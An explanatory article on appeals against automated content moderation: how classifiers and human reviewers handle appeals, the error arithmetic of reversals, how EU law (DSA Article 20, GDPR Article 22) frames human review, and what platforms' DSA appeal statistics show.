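# Appeals against automated moderation: AI triage, human review and the misuse of appeals

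## How appeals work when software makes the first decision

Content moderation is the enforcement of an online platform's rules on what people post and how they behave. A platform that finds a breach can delete the post, show it to fewer people, limit what the account can do, or ban the account. On the largest platforms, software now takes most of these steps without anyone reviewing the individual case. An appeal is a request that someone review such a decision. The appellant, who files the appeal, is usually a person, sometimes a business, and lately also a program that files appeals without a person deciding on each one.

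Platforms had already used software for years to filter spam and match known images of child abuse when, in 2020, the pandemic suddenly reduced the number of moderators at work and companies began to rely on software much more. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, argued then that the new automation should be transparent, easy to appeal and temporary. In 2026 it concluded that the automation had become permanent and that many of the safeguards were still not fully in place.

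### From upload to outcome

Suppose a nurse uploads a video of wounded people arriving at her hospital. Software first compares the file with material that the platform has already judged to break its rules. It does this using a hash, a short string of characters computed from a file and used to identify it. Some hashes match only exact copies. Others also match near-copies, such as the same picture at a different size, according to *Common Automation Models* by the Trust and Safety Professional Association (TSPA). Near-matching catches people who try to evade detection by putting a border around a banned video. But it doesn't take context into account, so a human rights group documenting a war crime can trigger the same match as the armed group that filmed it.

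The nurse's video is new and matches nothing, so it goes to a classifier, a model trained on examples that human reviewers have labelled as breaking a rule or not. The classifier produces a score, which is roughly how likely the video is to break the rule on graphic violence. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a process in which one model makes the prediction and a separate system determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a human reviewer.

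That choice depends on thresholds. In an invented example, the platform deletes everything that scores 0.90 or more and sends everything between 0.60 and 0.90 to a person. If the nurse's video scores 0.93, it is deleted without human review. If it scores 0.85, it goes to a reviewer who, under the practice described in Meta's *How review teams work* (2024), would have the language and subject knowledge for the case. A platform that lowers the upper threshold removes more gore but also more videos like the nurse's. Meta lowered its threshold for violent and graphic content after the Hamas attacks of October 7, 2023. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to rule independently on its moderation, later said that this may have contributed to the wrongful removal of a post about Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza.

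After the video is removed, the nurse receives a notice. This notice matters because many users first learn that a rule exists when they break it. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) makes this point, citing earlier research. If the notice only names a rule, the nurse has to guess how the software classified her video. She may also find a strike on her account, which counts towards heavier penalties later.

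If the platform allows appeals against this kind of decision, she presses a button and perhaps writes a few lines. Software or staff then sort the incoming appeals, a step called triage, and pass hers to the person or system that decides it. The platform either upholds the removal or reverses it. If it reverses the removal, the video returns and the strike should be removed too. If she loses, she may be able to take the case to a body outside the platform, and European law gives users in the EU several rights of this kind.

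### Where software can stand in the appeal itself

Human review means that a person examines the individual case and has the power to change the outcome. Software can be used at several points in an appeal, and some of these uses still allow for human review.

Ranking does, on paper. Software puts the appeals in order and a reviewer works down the list. But the order matters a great deal when the list never ends. For first reviews, Meta puts the potentially most harmful content at the top, which is sensible when the aim is to find harm. Carried over to appeals it would be perverse, since the appellants with the best cases are the ones whose posts were harmless all along, and they would wait longest. Some cases run out of time altogether. In a case that Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures OSB 1* (2024) records, a user reported an AI-made image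 on Instagram as pornography. Meta's system closed the report after 48 hours without review, then automatically closed the appeal as well. Once the Oversight Board took the case, Meta removed the image and disabled the account that had posted it. (The user there was appealing against a decision to leave something up. Appeals run in both directions, though most of the argument concerns removals.)

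Grouping duplicates lets one reviewer's ruling settle many appeals at once. A person still makes the decision, but it covers the whole group, and a caption that makes one copy different may go unread. Reviewing copies one by one can produce inconsistent rulings. Meta once mistakenly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to its matching bank, and software removed copies across the platform. According to the Oversight Board's 2022 decision, 215 users appealed and 210 won. Meta later reversed all the remaining removals too, so the other five appeals should also have succeeded. A single ruling for the group would have granted all 215 appeals or rejected them all.

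*Risks & Benefits of LLMs & GenAI for Platform Integrity, Healthcare Diagnostics* (2025), a survey, proposes that when an app developer appeals, the reviewer should receive a machine-written summary of the evidence behind the original decision. The reviewer would still make the final decision. But the proposed summary sets out the case for the removal, and Blackwell describes moderators as getting through hundreds of items a day at a few seconds each. A reviewer with that workload may well read only the summary.

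Software can also produce a pre-decision, which is an outcome that a machine proposes or imposes before any human review. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) describes a language-model system that does this for sellers' appeals on an e-commerce platform. The system draws on past cases in which one employee rejected an appeal and a second employee checked the rejection, and it treats the second employee's ruling as the correct answer. A perfect score would therefore mean that the system always agreed with the second employee, even when that employee was wrong. If a person then confirms each proposal, that person's control over the outcome depends on how often they have the time and authority to disagree.

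When software decides an appeal, no person is responsible for the case. Wrongly granting an appeal mainly harms other users, while wrongly rejecting one leaves the appellant without a remedy. Meta's software removed the Al-Shifa post and then rejected the appeal without another review, relying on the same kind of evidence both times. According to the Oversight Board, the appeal was rejected because the classifiers showed "a high confidence level" that the post broke the rules.

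In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), which announces a gradual move to AI-led enforcement, Meta says that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Users can still appeal the removal of a post, but Meta does not commit to having people make the final decision on those appeals.

### Two kinds of error, and what they add up to

An appeal system can uphold a wrong decision or reverse a right one, where "wrong" means wrong by the platform's own rules, whether or not those rules are good. When the system upholds a wrong decision, an identifiable person has lost both the original decision and the appeal. When it reverses a right one, a forbidden post becomes visible again, and usually no particular person is there to complain, though a woman depicted in a faked nude is an exception.

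How many people are we talking about? Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, give the basic sum. If a platform makes a million removals and 99% of them are correct, about 10,000 are wrong. Now add some invented but not outlandish behaviour. One in five of the wronged users appeals, which makes 2,000 good appeals. Of the 990,000 users whose posts did break the rules, one in a hundred appeals anyway, which makes 9,900 bad ones. Let the appeal system be right 95% of the time on both sorts:

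| | Appeals filed | Platform reverses | Platform upholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decision was wrong | 2,000 | 1,900 | 100 |
| First decision was right | 9,900 | 495 | 9,405 |

The system wrongly reverses almost five times as many decisions as it wrongly upholds, because most of the people who appealed had broken the rules. The table leaves out most of the wronged users, the 8,000 who never appealed, and a manager who looked only at the table might decide to be stricter. With the 100 who appealed and lost, that leaves 8,100 of the original 10,000 wronged users without a correction, even though the first decision was 99% accurate and the appeal was 95% accurate.

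Real platforms do worse than 99%, by their own count. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the share of correct removals at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. This is an internal estimate based on reviewers' labels for samples of removed content, and it covers mistakes by human moderators as well as by software. The error rate also depends heavily on the denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says that roughly one removal in ten was a mistake, but that fewer than one in a thousand of all posts were removed by mistake. People made hundreds of billions of posts that quarter, so that upper limit would allow for at least a hundred million mistaken removals, and a very large number of people with a legitimate grievance.

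### What an appeal is for

The obvious purpose of an appeal is to correct a mistake in an individual case. If that were the only purpose, a sufficiently accurate machine could decide appeals and nobody would have grounds to object.

People also want to be heard and to get an answer. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction* (2026), a study of automated recruitment, builds on older research on fair procedure, which finds that much of a procedure's value lies in giving people a say in decisions about them and a way to challenge those decisions. Its hypothesis is that applicants value an appeal more when a human is already involved than when the AI decides alone, because having a say is worth more if a person with authority can act on it. This is a hypothesis rather than a finding, and it concerns hiring, which differs from moderation. Still, if the older research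 is right, an instant automatic rejection fails the nurse in one respect even when it is correct, because nobody weighed the reasons she gave.

Appeals can also reveal faults in the moderation system. The cartoon case is the clearest example, mainly because the appeals didn't lead to a timely fix. Although 98% of them succeeded, which plainly pointed to an error earlier in the process, the image stayed in the matching bank until the Oversight Board took up the case. Reviewers kept restoring copies while the bank kept triggering removals. The Board recommended that Meta re-examine any banked item with high rates of appeal and of successful appeal. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* lists the recommendation as "implementing in part".

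Agarwal and colleagues turn the same idea into a formal check. Let *D* be the number of removals in some defined group, *R* the number the platform later reversed on appeal, and *ε* the share of those reversals that were themselves mistakes. The number of wrongful removals is then at least (1 − *ε*)*R*. It may be far higher, since plenty of people never appeal, but it cannot be lower. So if the platform has promised in advance an error rate of at most *b*, it has broken the promise whenever

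(1 − *ε*)*R* / *D* > *b*.

In the paper's example, a platform promises that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong. It makes a million removals and reverses 47,000 of them on appeal. That is 4.7%, so the platform has broken its promise unless more than 36% of the appeals it granted were granted by mistake.

Reversals can reveal errors, but a low count of them doesn't show that moderation is accurate, because a platform can lower the count by granting fewer appeals, without correcting any wrongful removals. A deeper problem, which Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge, is that the second review shares the platform's policy, training and tooling. If everyone at the platform misreads a rule the same way, reviewers will uphold the misreading on appeal. This is a good part of the case for review by outsiders.

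### Enough to look again, enough to overturn

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) separates two easily confused standards for how much evidence an appellant should have to show. The triggering standard requires a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review. The overturn standard requires enough evidence to reverse the decision.

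In one of their examples, a bank's automated system refuses a woman a mortgage because her debts are too high for her income. She works out the ratio herself and finds it below the limit. Her arithmetic may not settle the matter, because the bank could hold records that she has forgotten, but it is ample reason for the bank to check its data and run the application again. In the nurse's case, a sentence such as "this is my hospital and I am documenting what happened" ought to be enough to trigger a review. Since anyone can type that sentence, somebody has to watch the video and read the rule before overturning the removal.

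The distinction matters because the work falls on the person with the least information. As Huang and Grote point out, the subject of the decision has to find the error, and the institution may prefer that she doesn't. If a platform won't accept an appeal without evidence strong enough to overturn the decision, she has to prove her case before anyone will review it. The model's general accuracy doesn't settle her case either. If the model is right 95% of the time, she is claiming to be in the other 5%, and a high score from the same model is weak evidence about whether she is.

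Anyone can meet a low standard for triggering human review, including people with no case. If one plausible sentence is enough, a spammer can have a language model write ten thousand versions, each worded differently, at little expense. The effort of writing an appeal used to discourage some people with no case. It still discourages wronged users who write slowly or in a second language, unless they also get help from a language model.

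Platforms respond with friction, meaning effort, delay or cost that they deliberately add to the appeals process, such as a longer form, a waiting period, an identity check or a fee. Every such barrier also stops some people with valid appeals. In the earlier invented example, suppose a new form turns away half of the bad appeals and one in five of the good ones. The queue falls from 11,900 to 6,550, which eases the reviewers' workload and probably lets them examine each remaining case more carefully. But 400 people whose posts broke no rule give up before anyone has seen their appeal. They are unlikely to be a random sample, and a group that appeals less gets less protection from the system.

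## What European law requires of human review

In the European Union, mainly the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 regulation of online services, limits how far platforms can make appeals harder to file or leave them entirely to software. Article 20 of the DSA requires some human involvement in deciding an internal complaint, the EU's term for an appeal to the platform itself. Lawyers disagree about how much involvement it requires.

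### The statement of reasons

Suppose the nurse whose hospital video a platform removed lives in Lyon. Under Article 17 the platform must give her a statement of reasons, as must every hosting service, however small. The legal scholar Martin Husovec (2024), in *Principles of the Digital Services Act*, lists the restrictions that require a statement: those on a post's visibility (including demotion), on payments, on use of the service and on the account. A warning label on her video would probably not count, so she could not use the complaint procedure in Article 20 against it either, because that article covers the same restrictions.

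In the statement, the platform must tell her what kind of restriction it imposed and which facts it relied on. It must name the law or platform rule, explain why the video breaks it, and tell her how to challenge the decision. Where relevant, it must also disclose its use of automated means. A link to the policy on graphic violence is therefore not enough. But the platform may use software to write the statement, and Husovec expects larger platforms to be more likely to do so.

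A platform need not give reasons to people whose contact details it lacks, or to senders of "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which mostly means spam. The second exception would not usually cover a network of bots that spreads war propaganda and sells nothing, so the platform would owe each account reasons. Removals that a public authority orders under the DSA's own procedure come with a separate explanation.

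### The internal complaint

The nurse then has six months to lodge an internal complaint, counted from the day she learns of the decision. The DSA grants this right only on online platforms of medium size or larger. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. If the platform acts on only part of a report, the person who posted and the person who reported can both complain about that decision at the same time.

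Users must be able to complain without paying a fee, and the complaint system must be easy to access and user-friendly. The DSA also requires the forms for reporting illegal content to be easy to access and user-friendly. Husovec argues that providers must therefore justify any extra burden on people who report content, and may not cap the number of reports from one internet address simply to save themselves work. The same reasoning ought to apply to a long complaint form or a waiting period. The DSA provides a more targeted remedy against people who keep filing manifestly unfounded complaints, suspension under Article 23.

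The platform must handle the complaint in a timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and non-discriminatory way. If it finds that its decision was wrong, it must reverse it without undue delay. Husovec infers from this that the platform may at first disable the nurse's video but not delete it, and must keep a copy for the six months so that the video can be restored.

In Huang and Grote's terms, Article 20 sets a standard for overturning a decision but no clear standard for triggering a review. The platform must answer even a complaint that says only "you're wrong" with a reasoned decision, and it must tell the complainant about the courts and about the out-of-court bodies that Article 21 provides for. The DSA doesn't specify what the reasoning should contain. Husovec thinks a platform owes complainants at least a proper response to their objections. If a nurse wrote that she was documenting the aftermath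 of an attack, a reply that only restated the rule on gore would not meet that minimum.

### Two readings of Article 20(6)

Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of suitably qualified people and "not solely on the basis of automated means". This could mean that a person must examine every complaint, or that software may decide most complaints while people supervise the system.

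The stricter reading starts from the word "decisions", which in the preceding paragraph of the article means the reasoned answers that a platform owes to individual complainants about specific pieces of content. If the word keeps that meaning, the platform may not rely on software alone for the nurse's answer, however carefully staff supervise the system in general. The article also joins the two conditions with "and", so anyone who thinks that supervising the system satisfies both has to explain what "not solely" adds.

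Fundamental rights also support human review of complaints. The DSA lets a platform make its first decision without human involvement, so the complaint is the only stage at which users can rely on the DSA for human involvement. Classifiers do badly with irony, dialect and news reporting, because the same words or images can be lawful in one setting and not in another. If the complaint is also automated, a user whose post depends on context may lose twice for the same reason. The UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression and the Council of Europe have both called on companies to make human review of moderation decisions available.

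The fullest argument for the looser reading is Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024), by Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman. They also start from the text, arguing that "supervision" suggests a higher-level role than examining each case. They then rely on recital 58, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, which describes complaint-handling systems that "are subject to human review where automated means are used". Grammatically, "subject to human review" applies to the systems, and the recital doesn't mention individual complaints at that point.

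A comparison with copyright law supports their reading. The EU's 2019 Copyright Directive provides that decisions to block or remove uploads "shall be subject to human review". So the legislature already had a plain formula for reviewing decisions when it chose different words for the Digital Services Act three years later. However, a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot remove a condition that the article imposes. A system could also be "subject to human review" because people review its output.

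Griffin and Stallman note that YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months. They quote the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, who expects even the contested fraction of such decisions to overload "anything but an impractically large workforce".

The cost argument against human review is much stronger for some kinds of content than for others. If, for illustration, one removal in a hundred led to a complaint, and a reviewer spent five minutes on each video and one minute on each comment, the videos would occupy about 16 people full time and the comments about 400. These estimates use worldwide removals, while the legal duty covers only the EU. Facebook alone had 15,000 moderators, by Griffin and Stallman's count. At one complaint per hundred removals, a large company could therefore afford human review, and easily for videos. At ten per hundred, or with bots filing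 complaints, the comments would need thousands of people.

Griffin and Stallman's stronger argument is that giving moderators more decisions to review may simply lead them to confirm more errors. People who work with decision software tend to defer to it, which is known as automation bias, and moderators on strict quotas have little time to question its decisions. Griffin and Stallman also doubt that having a badly paid worker on another continent glance at a user's post serves her dignity. The DSA contains almost nothing on these workers' pay, training or conditions, which would be odd if its complaint system depended on large numbers of them.

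They would instead have policy experts review statistically representative samples of decisions. The software would have to show the experts what triggered a decision, and their corrections would feed back into the software. If it kept confusing reports about terrorism with terrorist recruitment, the experts would identify the features that separate the two. The proposal makes an exception for people who lose a whole account, who should generally be able to have a real exchange with a human representative unless the account was, say, a duplicate or a source of spam.

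### A complaint that only a model has read

Consider a platform whose model rejects 100,000 complaints in a month, the nurse's among them, and sends each complainant a machine-written explanation. Afterwards, qualified staff draw 2,000 of the rejections at random. They re-examine these, restore the posts that the model got wrong and pass their corrections to the engineers. If the model was wrong in 5% of its rejections, 5,000 people with good complaints have lost. The staff will find about 100 of them. (All these numbers are invented.)

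On the strict reading, the platform has broken the law in at least 98,000 cases. It may also have done so in the other 2,000, because a person became involved only after the decision. The nurse's complaint had a 2% chance of being seen by a person.

On the looser reading, the platform probably complies, provided that its staff can act on what they find. The sampling also puts the model's error rate at about 5%, give or take one percentage point, which is a much more reliable estimate than 100,000 hurried reviews would give.

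The strict reading fits the text better, though "supervision" and the recital leave room for argument. A defender of the platform could say that no decision is "solely" automated, because people wrote the rules, labelled the training data and set the thresholds. Griffin and Stallman do describe all content moderation as a hybrid of people and machines. But if that were enough, "not solely" would exclude nothing, because every moderation system involves people in this way. Sampling is still a better way to improve the software than hurried review of everything.

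A random sample also gives weak protection to small groups. The EFF cites leaked documents showing that Meta's software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. Suppose 1% of the rejected complaints concern Arabic posts and the model gets 77% of those wrong. The sample will contain about 20 such complaints. They will raise the overall error rate from 5% to about 5.7%, an increase within the sample's margin of error. Staff will miss the problem unless they break the results down by language.

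What staff do after finding an error matters as much. If they discover that the model has been wrongly rejecting complaints about hospital footage, they can still give the nurse her human review, though late, by reopening every one of those complaints. Merely adjusting the model for future complaints would leave her without a review.

The strict reading also has awkward results. Article 20(6) makes no exception for complaints that succeed, so a person would have to check before a platform restored a post, even if the removal was an obvious matching error that software could reverse within seconds. The person who appealed would probably not object to automatic restoration, but someone who had reported the post might. A platform could also claim to meet the strict reading with reviewers who click "confirm" every four seconds. Older European law is useful in addressing this second problem.

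For account bans, the two readings lead to almost the same practice. Griffin and Stallman want a person involved, and Meta says it provides one. The remaining dispute is about individual posts.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Moderation can fall under this rule because posts and accounts contain personal data. Some lawyers think it nearly always does, because the user's agreement with the platform is a contract and enforcing a contract has legal effects. This argument is more convincing when a shop loses its account than when someone loses a single comment.

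The EU's Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 broadly in December 2023. A bank had made the final decision on a loan but relied heavily on a credit score from SCHUFA, a German company. The court held that producing the score could itself be the automated decision if the bank's action depended strongly on it. It also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people don't have to object before it protects them. Europe's data protection authorities likewise expect human involvement to be more than a token gesture, according to their guidance.

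If a model proposes to reject the nurse's complaint and reviewers almost always click "confirm" on its proposals, the proposal may count as the decision under the GDPR. A court might well apply the same approach to "not solely" in the DSA because the wording is so close, but it doesn't have to, and the two laws have different purposes.

The prohibition has three exceptions: a company may decide by software alone if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if she explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and protects her rights. Under the first two, she can give her view, contest the outcome and demand that a person at the company intervene. Each person has this right individually, so reviewing only a sample of decisions would not satisfy it. Under the third, the authorising law determines the protection. If the DSA is such a law, as some lawyers argue, its protection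 is Article 20, and what that requires again depends on the meaning of Article 20(6).

This section describes the 2016 wording of Article 22. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to rewrite the article as a list of circumstances in which solely automated decisions are lawful. The proposal would also make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. These changes would make automated first decisions easier to justify, but they would not change the DSA's separate rule on complaints.

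### What digital-rights groups ask for

The Santa Clara Principles are a voluntary standard that civil-society groups relaunched in 2021. As quoted by the EFF, they allow companies to make first decisions to remove posts by automated means, with or without human review, if the companies have "sufficiently high confidence" in the quality and accuracy of the process. The Principles are stricter on appeals, where they call for human review by a person or panel that had no part in the first decision. Article 20 of the DSA does not require this separation.

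The EFF recommends that appeals be "promptly evaluated and decided by human moderators". Software could still flag and prioritise cases. But staff who audit 2,000 rejections out of 100,000 have not decided the other 98,000, so the model in the example would clearly fail this test. The EFF also recommends letting users add context when they appeal and auditing regularly for bias, with particular attention to languages with little training data.

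Neither document binds a platform. When complaints pile up, a platform can review them both "promptly" and "by human moderators" only if it hires more people or shortens each review. Griffin and Stallman's objection about hurried moderators applies to the EFF's recommendation as much as to the strict reading of the DSA. However, the recommendation lets the appellant check for herself whether a person decided her case.

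### Enforcement against Meta

The European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms under the DSA, has pursued Meta over whether users can appeal effectively, a more basic question than who decides the appeals. It opened proceedings in April 2024. In October 2025, it reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram did not allow users to challenge moderation decisions effectively, as set out in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). Both services had an appeal function, but according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, users could not explain why they were appealing or supply evidence.

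On those findings, the nurse could have pressed a button to contest the removal but had nowhere to write that it was her hospital. A human reviewer would have had much the same information as the classifier, namely the video and the rule. Article 20(3) requires a complaint system to enable users to submit "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated complaints", which seems difficult without a text box.

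Meta disagreed that it had breached the DSA, as RTÉ's *EU finds Meta and TikTok in breach of transparency rules* reported. The findings were preliminary, and Meta could inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing before any final decision. The penalty could reach 6% of Meta's worldwide annual turnover, or more than €12 billion according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*.

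The matter ended without a fine. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* records that on 30 November 2026 the Commission made a set of promises from Meta legally binding and gave the company four months, until the end of March 2027, to carry them out. Meta will add a text box in which users can explain a complaint and let them attach up to three files. It will also cut the number of clicks needed to report illegal content from between 11 and 20 to two, according to The Brussels Times. Fakti.bg's *Meta avoids EU fine but changes Facebook and Instagram* quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying that the company had agreed to changes giving EU users "more detailed appeal options". Separate DSA investigations into Meta, on matters such as deceptive advertising, continue.

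The change is useful because it lets appellants add reasons and evidence to a case that software has already judged once. Without them, even a careful reviewer may repeat the first mistake. But none of the reported commitments covers who will read what appellants submit. Meta could pass the nurse's explanation and her three files to a model, let the model reject the complaint, and still keep every reported commitment. The Commission could accept the commitments without deciding whether that would satisfy Article 20(6).

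### The complaint over YouTube's reasons

A text box helps only users who know what to write in it. *Complaint against Google Ireland Limited*, by the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), addresses this problem. GFF, a Berlin non-profit that litigates to defend civil liberties, complained to Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, on behalf of Liz Carolan, a YouTube user in Dublin. The complaint is formally about Article 17 and about Article 24(5), which obliges platforms to send their statements of reasons to a public EU database. GFF's argument also bears on Article 20, because it holds that people who get only generic reasons cannot use the complaint system effectively.

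GFF's evidence comes from that database. When YouTube removes something as hate speech, it enters the same text in the field for explaining the breach and the field for the facts of the case. That text is a general description of the policy, which covers topics such as slurs, stereotypes and conspiracy theories. For breaches of its advertising rules, Google states that it considers the content of the ad, the page it leads to and the history of the account. This applies to every ad, so it doesn't explain why a particular ad broke the rules. GFF also cites an analysis of the last three months of 2024, which found that 43.5% of YouTube's decisions gave a general violation of platform rules as the ground.

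GFF wants Google to specify what it objects to in the content it removes. If Google removes a post for offering a dangerous product, GFF says it should name the type of product, such as a firearm or tobacco. If it removes misinformation, it should identify the false statement.

The database entries do not settle what users are told, because the notices sent to users could be more detailed. GFF argues that any such difference would itself breach Article 24(5), which requires platforms to submit the complete statement and lets them leave out only personal data. That may be correct, but the harm would be different. Google would have withheld information from the public, while its users could still argue their cases. A YouTube user whose notice is as generic as the database entries has to guess which part of her video to defend.

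## What the large platforms' appeal figures show

Users who complain to the platforms win surprisingly often, even though many of them have only a generic notice to argue against. In the second half of 2025, the largest platforms in the EU decided 45.3 million internal complaints for which they disclosed the outcome. They wholly or partly reversed their own decision in 17.7 million of these, or 39.1%. The totals come from *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, an independent tabulation of the reports that platforms must publish under the DSA. The rates differ enormously between services:

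| Service | Complaints | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 17.8 million | not disclosed |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| Facebook and Instagram, combined | 15.3 million | about 36% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

The overall rate depends a good deal on which services it includes. Without TikTok it would be 35.5%, and without YouTube about 44.5%.

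### How reliable the totals are

Platforms compile these figures themselves. According to the European Commission, earlier reports varied widely in format and categories, but since July 2025 platforms have had to use common templates. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the same half-year's reports from eight social media platforms with the public database of statements of reasons, and still found problems at all eight. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative against users' content for breaking its rules, but the database held only 170,000 of them. X reported 21 million such actions and had submitted none to the database.

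In *From Reports to Reality*, Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025) added up the removals listed by category in Instagram's first DSA report and found that they fell 71 million short of the stated total of 76 million. The total included "other violations" that Instagram didn't break down. By the fourth report, the gap had shrunk to about 148,000.

The services listed individually in the tabulation account for 41.2 million decided complaints, about 4 million fewer than its total. Small services are unlikely to make up the difference, because the list appears to run from largest to smallest and ends at 131,000. The rates for single services are therefore safer to use than the total. The tabulation also counts partial reversals together with full ones, but this matters little because, according to Trujillo and colleagues, Pinterest was the only one of the eight social platforms to report any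 partial reversals, at 0.5%. Figures can also change after publication. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) replaced the company's original report about five weeks after its release.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives a lower rate. By its count, users had appealed against 165 million decisions since the DSA began to apply, and platforms had reversed 30% of them. Spread over two years, that is about 41 million appeals per half-year, close to the tabulation's volume. The Commission published this count on 17 February 2026. Its *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) puts the deadline for reports on the second half of 2025 at the end of that month. The 30% therefore probably rests on older reports in incompatible formats, and it may cover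 a different set of platforms, so the rise from 30% to 39% doesn't show that moderation got worse.

Press coverage of the new reports for the first half of 2026 gives removals and staffing but no complaint outcomes. TikTok removed about 104 million items, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. It had 3,738 moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024. Social Media Today also reported that the number of EU moderators at Meta fell from about 7,700 in March to about 5,900. Unless complaints fall too, the remaining staff will have less time for each complaint, or software will decide more of them.

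### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Reversal rates don't measure how often a platform's moderation is wrong. TikTok reverses its decision in 46% of complaints, the highest rate among the big social platforms, and YouTube does so in under 10%, the lowest. Yet by the platforms' own estimates, TikTok's automated moderation is more accurate than YouTube's. Under the new templates, platforms report the precision of their automated moderation, meaning the share of its removals that were correct. Trujillo and colleagues list 97.6% for TikTok and 86.4% for YouTube's moderation of users' content, which implies error rates of 2.4% and nearly 14%.

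YouTube's estimate may be misleading, since the company also reported that its software catches only 0.15% of the content that breaks its rules. But the two orderings could easily both be right, because the people who complain are a small and unusual group. TikTok reported taking about 259 million actions on its own initiative and deciding 15.4 million complaints, so at most about 6% of those actions led to a complaint.

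Two hypothetical platforms each remove a million posts and always decide appeals correctly. On the first, 1% of removals are wrong. Half of the wronged users appeal, as does one in 200 of the other users, which makes 5,000 justified appeals and 4,950 unjustified ones. The reversal rate is about 50%. On the second platform, 10% of removals are wrong, but only one user in a hundred appeals, whether wronged or not. That makes 1,000 justified appeals and 9,000 unjustified ones, so the reversal rate is 10%, a fifth of the first platform's, even though the second platform made ten times as many mistakes.

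A reversal rate equals the error rate only in special cases, such as the second platform's, where wronged users are as likely to appeal as everyone else and every appeal is decided correctly. This is unlikely on real platforms. Users who know their video broke no rule have more reason to appeal than users who knowingly broke one, but if appealing takes no effort and carries no risk, rule-breakers have little reason not to try. YouTube's low reversal rate would be consistent with many such appeals, and YouTube suspended far more users for unfounded complaints than any other platform.

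The reversal rate also depends on the standard reviewers apply. A platform might remove posts at a score of 0.90 and then restore any post on appeal unless a reviewer is sure it broke the rules. Many of those restorations would reflect leniency towards posts the platform still considers doubtful. Another platform might tell reviewers to uphold the removal unless the mistake is obvious. The first platform will have the higher reversal rate even if both make the same number of mistakes.

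New evidence can have the same effect, and it may explain part of the very high rates at the shopping services. Most of Google Shopping's actions happen before a listing becomes public, according to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025). For example, Google might block a listing for a child's car seat because the shop has not supplied a safety certificate. If the shop appeals with the certificate and wins, Google records a reversal, although it was right to block the listing on the information it had. Meta's rate may rise for a similar reason once Facebook and Instagram let users explain their complaints and attach files.

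Platforms count different things. Google Search records some of its actions by web address, some by image and some by whole domain, so one action may affect a single page or thousands. TikTok's removals rose from 27.8 million in the first half of 2025, as reported in TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025), to about 112 million in the second, but the later figure included comments for the first time, according to Global Dating Insights' *TikTok*. Removing a comment matters much less than removing a video, and the comment's author is probably less likely to complain.

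Platforms also use different outcome categories. *Report Appeals*, from Tumblr's owner, Automattic, classes 159 of 161 appeals about past reports as "invalid", two as rejected and none as approved. Larger platforms report some complaints that never led to a decision, for example because the user withdrew them. If a platform receives 1,000 complaints, sets 600 aside as invalid, grants 200 and rejects 200, its reversal rate is 20% if all complaints are counted, or 50% if only decided ones are.

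The overall rate of 39.1% is even more uncertain because it leaves out Google Search, which had the most complaints but whose outcomes are missing. The rate across all the services would be 28% if Google had rejected all 17.8 million complaints and 56% if it had granted them all, though neither extreme is likely.

### What reversals can prove

Although reversals are poor material for estimating how many removals were wrong, they can establish a minimum. Agarwal and colleagues, the Meta staff who proposed using reversals to check a platform's promised error rate, derive this minimum with five quantities:

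- *D* is the number of automated removals in a defined group, such as removals of German-language videos under one policy in one month.
- *F* is the number of those removals that were wrong by the platform's own rules. Nobody can observe it directly.
- *R* is the number of those removals that the platform reversed on appeal, with each removal counted once at most.
- *ε* (epsilon) is the share of those reversals that were not true concessions. A true concession is a reversal in which the platform correctly recognises, on the original evidence, that its removal broke its own rules.
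- *b* is the error budget, the largest share of wrong removals that the platform has promised in advance to allow.

The minimum is then

*F* ≥ (1 − *ε*)*R*.

Each reversal in the count belongs to a different removal in the group. Setting aside the reversals that were not true concessions leaves (1 − *ε*)*R* separate removals, each of which was wrong. These are some or all of the wrongful removals in the group, so their number cannot be greater than *F*.

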